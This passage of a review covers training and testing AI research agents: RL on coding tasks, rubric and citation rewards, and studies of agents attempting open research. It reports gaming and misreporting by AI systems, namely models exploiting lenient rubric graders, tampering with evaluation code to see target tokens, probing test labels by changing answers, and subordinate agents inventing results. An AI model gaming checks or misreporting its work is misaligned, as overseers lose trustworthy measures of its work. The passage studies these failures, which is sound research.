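Agents work for much longer than that. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts and scored by hidden checks. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to change an existing code repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specified result in a command-line environment.

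The reward was the fraction of the requested checks that an attempt passed, but dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but failed 1 of 100 tests of existing behaviour scored 0. Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful for training. If the model fully solves a task only 5% of the time, two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would teach it nothing under pass-or-fail scoring. With partial credit, the program can still rank eight incomplete attempts.

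The training used a variant of GRPO and went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each. Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. Two used different harnesses from the one in training, and all but two of the six appeared after the training tasks had been collected.

| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
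|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | New harness and much longer tasks | 5% | 25% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

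Some of these gains are uncertain on their own. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to completing 5. The gain on Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 combined is 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model also worked more directly, as its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

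Before training, the model often came close. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that the model could solve only after training, and found four differences:

- It met every requirement. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all.
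- It tested what the task asked for. The original model had tended to test only the cases its own code already handled.
- It protected what already worked. Asked to stop a website's layout from shifting, the original model deleted two components that it should have kept, while the trained model first listed what had to stay.
- It found independent ways to check its work. For a program that decompresses files, it had no test files or reference program, so it wrote a compressor to make some.

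None of the training tasks involved compression, so the last habit seems to have carried over to a new subject. In earlier work by the same group, training on office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Both results are some evidence against Reed's view that practice on such tasks carries over very little.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and earns money from this kind of data. They trained the model once and ran each test once, except for two baselines, which they took from public results. They also chose their examples from the trained model's new successes, so the examples don't show how often it still makes the old mistakes.

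Reinforcement learning taught the model useful habits, such as rereading the requirements and checking that nothing else has broken, from a modest set of 1,700 tasks. It took only eight attempts per task, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Patel describes. But a working programmer would need far less practice to learn the same habits, and a few critical reviews from a colleague might be enough.

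### Research that lasts for days

Of the benchmarks in the two studies, SWE-Marathon most resembles a long project. Experts estimate that its tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, or ten working weeks, though the agents have at most ten hours. The improvement on it is encouraging for long work in general, but each task has a specification, and hidden tests check whether the agent has met it. Over several days, a researcher may discover that the question was wrong, an early result was an accident, or the whole approach should be dropped. Neither study required a model to make such judgments, so neither shows whether training improves them.

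Of the four habits, independent checking is the most relevant to research judgement. On one physics problem, the original model assumed that two dimensions could be treated as one, then built a test that relied on the same assumption. The trained model built a case with a known exact solution and found a fault in its program before submitting. A similar habit could have helped the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which concluded from six failed statistics that looking inside a model doesn't help. But that agent had no specification to compare its conclusion with, and would also have had to notice that the conclusion needed checking.

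Developers could instead train directly on long projects, but this would be slow and expensive. Eight attempts at a two-day project take 16 days of agent time and, with pass-or-fail scoring, yield at most 8 bits of information. Partial credit would raise that limit if someone could define in advance what counts as progress.

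## Training models on research that has no answer key

To train research judgement directly, developers would have to score many attempts at real research, which would be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their two agents six days and $3,000 in credits to pay for the model. On that budget, a single group of 64 rollouts on one question, for example, would cost $192,000. Both agents spent less than half of their credits, so the bill might be under $96,000, but neither figure includes the chips for the experiments or the experts who read the papers. The 64 rollouts could run at the same time, but if each update of the model has to wait for the previous one, 100 updates at six days each would take 600 days.

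Research quality also has several dimensions. One expert gave an agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 out of 4 for clarity, and rejected it. Training needs a single number, so somebody must decide how much originality makes up for unclear writing. Experts often disagree about such judgments, and about half of the variation in scores in the NeurIPS reviewing tests was subjective. Some of the best evidence of quality also arrives too late for training, since a good paper may take years to influence other researchers.

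Developers therefore need a substitute for the judgement they care about. They can measure the results of short experiments, have a model grade the work against a rubric, or train a model to predict what researchers will prefer or experiments will support.

### Running the ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests a model's research ideas automatically. The model describes an idea in words, a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of chips runs the result. They tested the system on two tasks. In one, the idea had to improve a GRPO program that trains a small model to do mathematics, and the score was the small model's accuracy on held-out problems. In the other, the idea had to make a 124-million-parameter language model learn faster, and the score was 1 divided by the loss after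 25 minutes of training. Ideas could range from a new setting to a new network design.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result from 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics problem and 90% of its ideas for the language model. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the rates fell to 42% and 78%. A score of zero can therefore result from poor coding as well as from a bad idea.

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. After each batch of 50 or 80 ideas, they showed the model earlier results and asked it for variants that combined the strengths of past successes, as well as ideas unlike any already tried. The share of variants grew over ten rounds.

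| Problem | Original program | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model to a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from students in a Stanford graduate course and from a public speed contest. The search narrowly beat the students, but it picked its winner from hundreds of ideas by their scores on the same held-out problems, so luck may explain the lead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the winning idea by the third round. It found that a simpler training formula worked better and then tuned the settings precisely. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding clearly better ideas as the search went on.

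They then used the same scores to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning. Its ideas improved on average, but the best idea in each round showed no upward trend. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with ideas that failed to run counting as zero. The final average was still below the unmodified program's 48%, and the model could raise its average simply by proposing changes that were easier to implement.

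The ideas also became much less varied. Two simple changes, swapping one standard normalisation layer for another and averaging saved copies of the model, made up 51 of the 128 ideas for the language model at the start and 119 of the 128 by the end. The model proposing the ideas also reasoned for less time, probably because the ideas it reasoned about longest were more complicated and failed more often.

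The training favours safe ideas because it optimises the average score. Suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and then scores 50%, an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and then scores 65%, and failed runs score zero. The safe idea averages 47.5% and the ambitious one only 26%, so GRPO will make the safe one more likely. A researcher who can try both several times and keep the best result should prefer the ambitious one. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, saw no clear gains early in training, and stopped.

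Even these small experiments take a lot of compute. Testing one language-model idea could occupy eight chips for 25 minutes, so a group of 128 ideas took up to 427 chip-hours, and the 68 rounds of training took up to 29,000. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas would help larger models.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Many questions have no experiment that a computer can run in 25 minutes. A rubric can still produce a number if a grader model decides which criteria an answer meets:

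reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a medical study gives a weight of 3 to a suitable control group, 2 to a large enough sample and 1 to a realistic budget. A plan that meets every criterion except sample size scores 4/6, or 0.67. GRPO can use this score in place of a verifier's.

Writing a good rubric for every question would take a lot of expert time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used models to extract rubrics from published papers instead. For each paper, a model described the researchers' original goal and listed features that any good plan for it must have. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A copy of the same model, which didn't change during training, graded the plan using the rubric. Because the rubric contains what the original researchers learned,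 the copy can grade plans that it couldn't write.

The main reward was the share of about ten criteria that the plan met. A plan got no credit for a criterion if the relevant part was vague, poorly justified or needlessly expensive, among other faults. Longer plans tend to meet more criteria, so any plan over 750 words lost a full point.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model generated before and after training. Three experts read the plans for each of 100 goals, which took 225 hours in total.

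| Which plan is better? | Experts' choices that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Tests its hypotheses soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Is feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but would be harder to carry out. The overall improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans. Still, the experts' comparison is stronger evidence than a rise in the training score, because the experts were independent of the grader.

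The experts also checked the rubrics and rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. When three leading models compared the same plans, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this means they agreed on about 65% of the plans. Model judges like these can detect an average difference over many plans but are unreliable on any single plan.

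The benefits of training also transferred between fields. A model trained only on medical goals scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals than it had before training, though here models did the grading. The model had probably learned what a thorough plan looks like in any field. Goel and colleagues suggest that their method mostly draws out planning ability the model already had.

### Grading a long report in stages

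A single score at the end of a long project doesn't show which decisions were good. In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and scored its work in four stages: planning, research, review and writing the answer. For each question, a judge model compares several attempts, writes criteria for each stage that separate better attempts from worse ones, and scores each attempt against them. The reward for a stage is its own score plus a weighted share of the scores of later stages, so a plan that looks ordinary can still get a high reward if it leads to excellent evidence.

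The agent also writes advice to itself after an attempt. The judge scores how useful the advice would be next time, which lets the model learn more from the same resource-intensive attempt.

The 8-billion-parameter agent's average score on four long-answer tests rose from 49.2 to 55.5. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 59.9. In shorter runs, stage-by-stage scoring and training on advice each beat scoring only the final answer, and combining them worked best. Each of those shorter runs took about eight days on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 3,100 chip-hours.

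In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build interactive web pages and directed feedback to individual tokens. A page with invalid code gets 0, one that would crash gets 0.1, and one that passes both checks gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many required features work. A judge model also identifies the code that probably caused each fault. If the page scored worse than the others in its group, training lowers the probability of the tokens in the faulty code three times as strongly as that of the page's other tokens. The share of tasks the model passed on the main test rose from about 27% to 41%.

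A broken button usually has a cause in the page's code, but research can be flawed even when the code works. In the table-data project, for example, the agent's code worked, so a judge would have had to find the flaw in its inference.

Reports are also easier to judge than discoveries. A good report covers the relevant sources, represents them accurately and synthesizes them, and a judge can check much of this against the sources. A discovery is a claim that no source contains, so somebody has to test it. A rubric can require a proposed drug trial to have a control group, but it can't determine whether the drug works. RubricEM's results are therefore evidence that rubrics can train a model to review existing knowledge, which researchers need, but not that they can train it to find something new.

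### When the score rises and the work doesn't improve

A model in training learns to please its grader, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader is biased if it consistently overvalues something, such as length or a confident claim to have met every requirement. Suppose two plans have true qualities of 0.60 and 0.55, and the grader's bias adds 0.02 to the first plan's score and 0.15 to the second's because the second is padded. The worse plan then scores 0.70 against 0.62, so training makes padding more common. Random grading errors largely average out over thousands of attempts, but bias pushes every update in the same direction.

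Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader applying the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models whether the model deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to earn credit on. The table shows the share of that credit that all three rejected.

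| Questions | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Scientific | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

Late in training, most of the new credit the model earned from the weak grader was undeserved. The model's training score kept rising, but its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted content that was on the right topic but wasn't what the criterion required.

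The three checking models matched human graders' judgments about as well as human graders match one another's. They scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

Using a stronger grader did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, only judges who applied the rubrics preferred its answers. Judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points but was less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, and few penalised adding false information.

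The same thing happened with the research plans. After about 120 training steps, scores from Goel and colleagues' own grader, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model of the same type and size as the grader wrongly gave credit for 37% of medical criteria, though Goel and colleagues made their grader stricter by having it list a plan's weaknesses first.

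Developers have several defences. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't need a second grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and measure the probability the same model assigns to that answer without the rubric. When the probability stops rising, real improvement has usually stopped too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on exactly the same target twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in rubrics and repairs them before training begins.

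The simplest way to check the training grader is to compare it with a stronger model, but a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger grader. Goel and colleagues say the company would need human experts, which brings back much of the expense that rubrics were meant to avoid.

Experiments are harder to game than graders, but models can still game them. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the language model so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without making the language model any better. The researchers had to fix the evaluation code and force the language model to predict one token at a time.

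### Learning what researchers value

Citations and reviews can also provide rewards, because researchers have already produced millions of them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had received significantly more citations. They trained models to read the title and abstract of each paper and pick the more cited one. They could use ordinary reinforcement learning because the citation counts show which choice is correct.

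In their tests, the model compares each pair of papers in both orders, and its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right paper both times. Independent random guesses would therefore be right about 25% of the time. The table shows the results for their 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
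| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics citations, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The judge slightly outperformed GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the first test. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or on closely matched topics, so the judge wasn't relying only on famous names or popular subjects. It had learned something about which work other researchers would value, and part of what it learned also applied in another field.

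Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model reads a recent paper and suggests several follow-up projects, the judge compares every pair, and each suggestion's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In 81.5% of cases, a majority of three leading models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any model judge, and learning from citations added 8.5 percentage points.

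Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact. Earlier work by Si and some of his colleagues found that models' ideas often look convincing but prove ineffective when human researchers carry them out. A model could also learn to propose whatever is fashionable, since fashionable work attracts citations.

Citations also reflect the average opinion of a field. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) finds that one researcher's taste can differ substantially from the population's. A reward based on citations could therefore discourage unpopular ideas that an unusually good researcher would pursue.

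### Predicting experiments before running them

A model can learn from how experiments turned out instead of from opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labelled by which idea did better on a published benchmark, and fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on them. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models fine-tuned on past outcomes make the best predictions about research ideas. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can save the computation for experiments whose outcome is uncertain.

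*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests whether lessons from past experiments help a model rank new ones. It uses more than 2,600 experiments in training and running language models, which took over 171,000 hours on H100 chips in total, or about 66 hours each. Lessons from the same setting improved the model's ranking, raising the rank correlation by 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. When an agent could run only a limited number of its ideas, using these rankings to choose among them increased its best improvement by 15.8%. The increase was 11.6% with lessons from other settings. Adding them could help more than switching to a different model or letting the same one reason for longer.

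Using predictions to choose experiments is safer than using them as a reward. If the predictor overrates an idea, the agent wastes one experiment and the result exposes the mistake, but if the same predictor supplies the reward, the model in training learns to produce more ideas that the predictor overrates. It may be best to let a predictor that needs little compute choose the experiments and to base the reward on the measured results, which would also reduce the number of compute-intensive runs.

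Early-stage judgement may be harder to improve. *rTaste* (2026) gives a model a recent paper and its code, and asks for five inexpensive experiments that would show whether a new direction is worth pursuing. The models' forecasts were better than guessing from a base rate, but letting the models read and search for themselves didn't measurably improve the forecasts. A team of agents also didn't propose measurably better experiments, on average, than a single agent using the same model.

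All these predictions need a result that somebody has already decided to measure. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose training models on the decisions that change a project, such as replacing a measurement that can't distinguish between two explanations, or rejecting an untestable question. Their main evidence is a drug-discovery project in which laboratory results changed the choice of targets, assays and molecules over five rounds. The project supports learning from experiments, but it doesn't show that a model trained on such decisions would make better ones. Their definition of progress would also be hard to turn into a reward, because it includes a well-supported finding that an effect doesn't replicate, whereas a score like Si and colleagues' rises only when the program performs better.

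## What agents did when given research questions

In 2024, METR compared agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems in which a verifier scores each attempt. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did, so shorter tests favored the agents.

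Those models are long out of date. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have since beaten expert results on similar problems. Researchers have also moved on to longer tests. Most of these still give the agent a score to improve, but a few rely entirely on expert judgement.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and some of their feedback will be wrong. In the experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters played the part of the human teacher and labelled which of two chat responses was better. A student with 4 billion parameters had to learn as much as possible from these unreliable labels. The score was the share of the gap between teacher and student that a training method recovered:

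share recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, cost about $18,000, and shared findings and code as they went. Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68.

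The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many working hours, and they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also check their score on the test data as often as they liked. Some agents found tricks that the researchers had not predicted. Some changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could score well without learning anything from the teacher.

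Wen and colleagues moved two of the methods the agents discovered to mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment but improved results by only half a point here, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting a judgment from the larger model.

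People also contributed more than the headline result suggests. The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction to start from. When they didn't, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar setup to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with it for about half an hour, and receive a score.

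The score combined three to five public tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the method achieved, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 5% would score 20%, and one that achieved no improvement on one of the tests would score zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

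For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research wrote 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflates it. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, or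 let the people revise theirs.

Starting an agent from one of the human ideas made no difference to its final score. Either the agents don't need such guidance or untested ideas don't help much. Wen and colleagues' agents did benefit from human directions, but those were broad and kept the agents from all pursuing the same ideas.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to commercial practice, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is better evidence than the failed trial with Sonnet 4 that an agent's work can carry over to a large model. But the agent was optimising for the same audit used in the comparison, and the early version had already received some safety training.

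People have already defined all these faults and learned to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research also involves tasks that are hard to supervise, where agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A rising score on such tasks would be little evidence that the work is sound.

### Trying to beat published methods

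A harder test is to ask an agent for a better method than the ones specialists have developed. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code, left the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the new one had improved on, and had the agent invent a new method.

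An agent running GPT-5 tried each problem three times, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. Only one of the 15 runs beat the best of the older methods. That run concerned a way of explaining predictions about data that change over time, and Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it also beat the published method. The details are less clear-cut:

| Method | First measure | Second measure |
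|---|---|---|
| Best older method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Published method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Higher is better on both measures. The agent's method was well ahead on the first but behind even the older method on the second. Averaging the two ratios puts it 7% ahead of the published method.

To find out what was holding the agent back, the researchers gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, which didn't help. They also told the agent the central idea of the published method. In two cases it implemented the idea but still scored below the older methods. In another it described the idea correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any, and its score was less than 2% of the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them.

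Many of the mistakes were mundane. One agent started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Another sent more than 55 messages checking on a job that had stalled. The agents' ideas also varied little. In more than 20 runs on one problem, they gave their methods different names but used the same recipe every time.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether agents can invent methods, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component of a system, such as the rule for updating parameters, and the new version has to work in at least three settings. A limit on model size stops the agent from winning simply by building a bigger network. On each measure, the worst of several human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50.

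The best human methods average only 42.6 because a single method rarely wins on every measure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 with its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three test runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished at 34.9 and GPT-5.4 at 27.8. The agents were supposed to invent new methods, but they could read the code of the human ones and would have scored higher by resubmitting the best one unchanged. The averages don't show how often an agent won on an individual task. Opus beat the human average in two areas, by 4 points in robotics and 9 in optimisation.

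Researchers routinely try ideas on small models and save the large runs for the promising ones. Lyu and colleagues also let agents do this on five tasks about pretraining language models, where an agent could exchange two of its three full-size test runs for up to 20 runs of various sizes. Most agents did worse with this option, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Giving agents web search or detailed explanations from the original papers helped only modestly, no more than ordinary trial and error did.

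Experts who examined the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown. When the agents did add something new, they seldom explained why it should work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports the same pattern in longer research and development tasks, and finds that the original solutions didn't come mainly from the highest-scoring models. Recombination is a normal part of research, and Clark thinks it makes up most of research, but the agents' combinations on *MLS-Bench* were usually worse than the best methods they drew on.

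### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues call their approach a shadow evaluation because the agent works on a question that a group of researchers has already studied in work not yet published. The findings are not online, so the agent cannot look them up or have memorised them. The researchers then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea came from collaborators at the UK AI Security Institute.

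One question, from the Toronto group, was about detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable. The other, from the institute itself, was whether one can measure, combine and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source control program. They could search the web, rent chips, delegate work to other agents and request feedback from several AI reviewers. The agents originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth when they submitted papers that their own reviewer still rejected.

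Viet Nguyen gave the paper on tables a 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6, and David Africa of the institute gave the paper on personality a 2 (reject). Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections didn't surprise most of them. Nine of the eleven who predicted specific events expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, but none did.

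The agents had largely overcome the practical problems that defeated GPT-5 in *ResearchGym*. They ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of chip-hours without serious trouble. Both reviewers were impressed with the literature reviews, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also thought one result was significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone didn't have this effect.

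### Where the judgement failed

Both agents stopped exploring far too early. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, so the agent ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The table agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly on the basis of small, artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work.

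The agents also chose their data poorly. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and formality, and its findings didn't hold when it extended them to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. It had trained the models on text typical of the trait, so they may have learned to use the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way. The table agent offered a simple detector that didn't look inside the model. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

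AI reviewers told the agents about many of these faults. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision. A person might have concluded that the project needed a new plan, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, and gave trivial complaints about as much attention as fatal ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Africa noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, the remaining ones were narrower and duller.

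The agents also budgeted badly. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 in model credits, and the table agent used about 40%. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models poorly estimate how much they can do in an hour because they learned about work from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

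The agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration at the start and later ignored them. Each had credit for one review by the best outside tool, but only one agent used it.

The agents showed little sign of dishonesty. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case. Both agents started with claims that would have been easy to promote and dropped them when the evidence went against them. They erred more by abandoning good questions after weak tests than by exaggerating.

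### What two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the research questions. Africa added a private remark to his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests that his approach influenced his judgment of it. But his main complaints, such as the hand-picked traits and the circular measurement, don't depend on that approach, and the AI reviewers made them too.

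A more serious gap is that no human worked under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a capable researcher new to the question might also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not how far they were behind a person with the same time.

The design may have encouraged some of the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may be why the table agent turned its failures into a general claim. A fault in OpenClaw also forced the researchers to reset the agents' sessions, 14 times for the table agent and 5 times for the other, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because both runs failed in similar ways.

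They tested the explanation by repeating the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own control program. This agent improved by finding a real dataset, but it made many of the same mistakes, including weak experiments and no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write.

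So two models from different companies, each in a different control program, had similar trouble with the same question. Newer models might do better, possibly much better, since Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did far better than Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games have a definite way to win, so the improvement may not extend to deciding whether a research result is worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, but no results had appeared by early October 2026.

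### Scores, chances to try and the standard to beat

Agents did best when they had a score, but having one did not guarantee good results. The table compares the tests by how often the agent could measure its progress and what it had to beat.

| Test | Scored attempts | Standard to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Unlimited | Known methods after a week of tuning | 0.97 against 0.23 |
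| Chen and colleagues | About 150 per fault | Untested ideas from researchers | Agents ahead on all seven faults |
| *ResearchGym* | About 8 per run | Best older method | Agent ahead in 1 of 15 runs |
| *MLS-Bench* | Up to 3 per task | Best human methods available | 36.0 against 42.6 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | None, only reviews | Acceptance at a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

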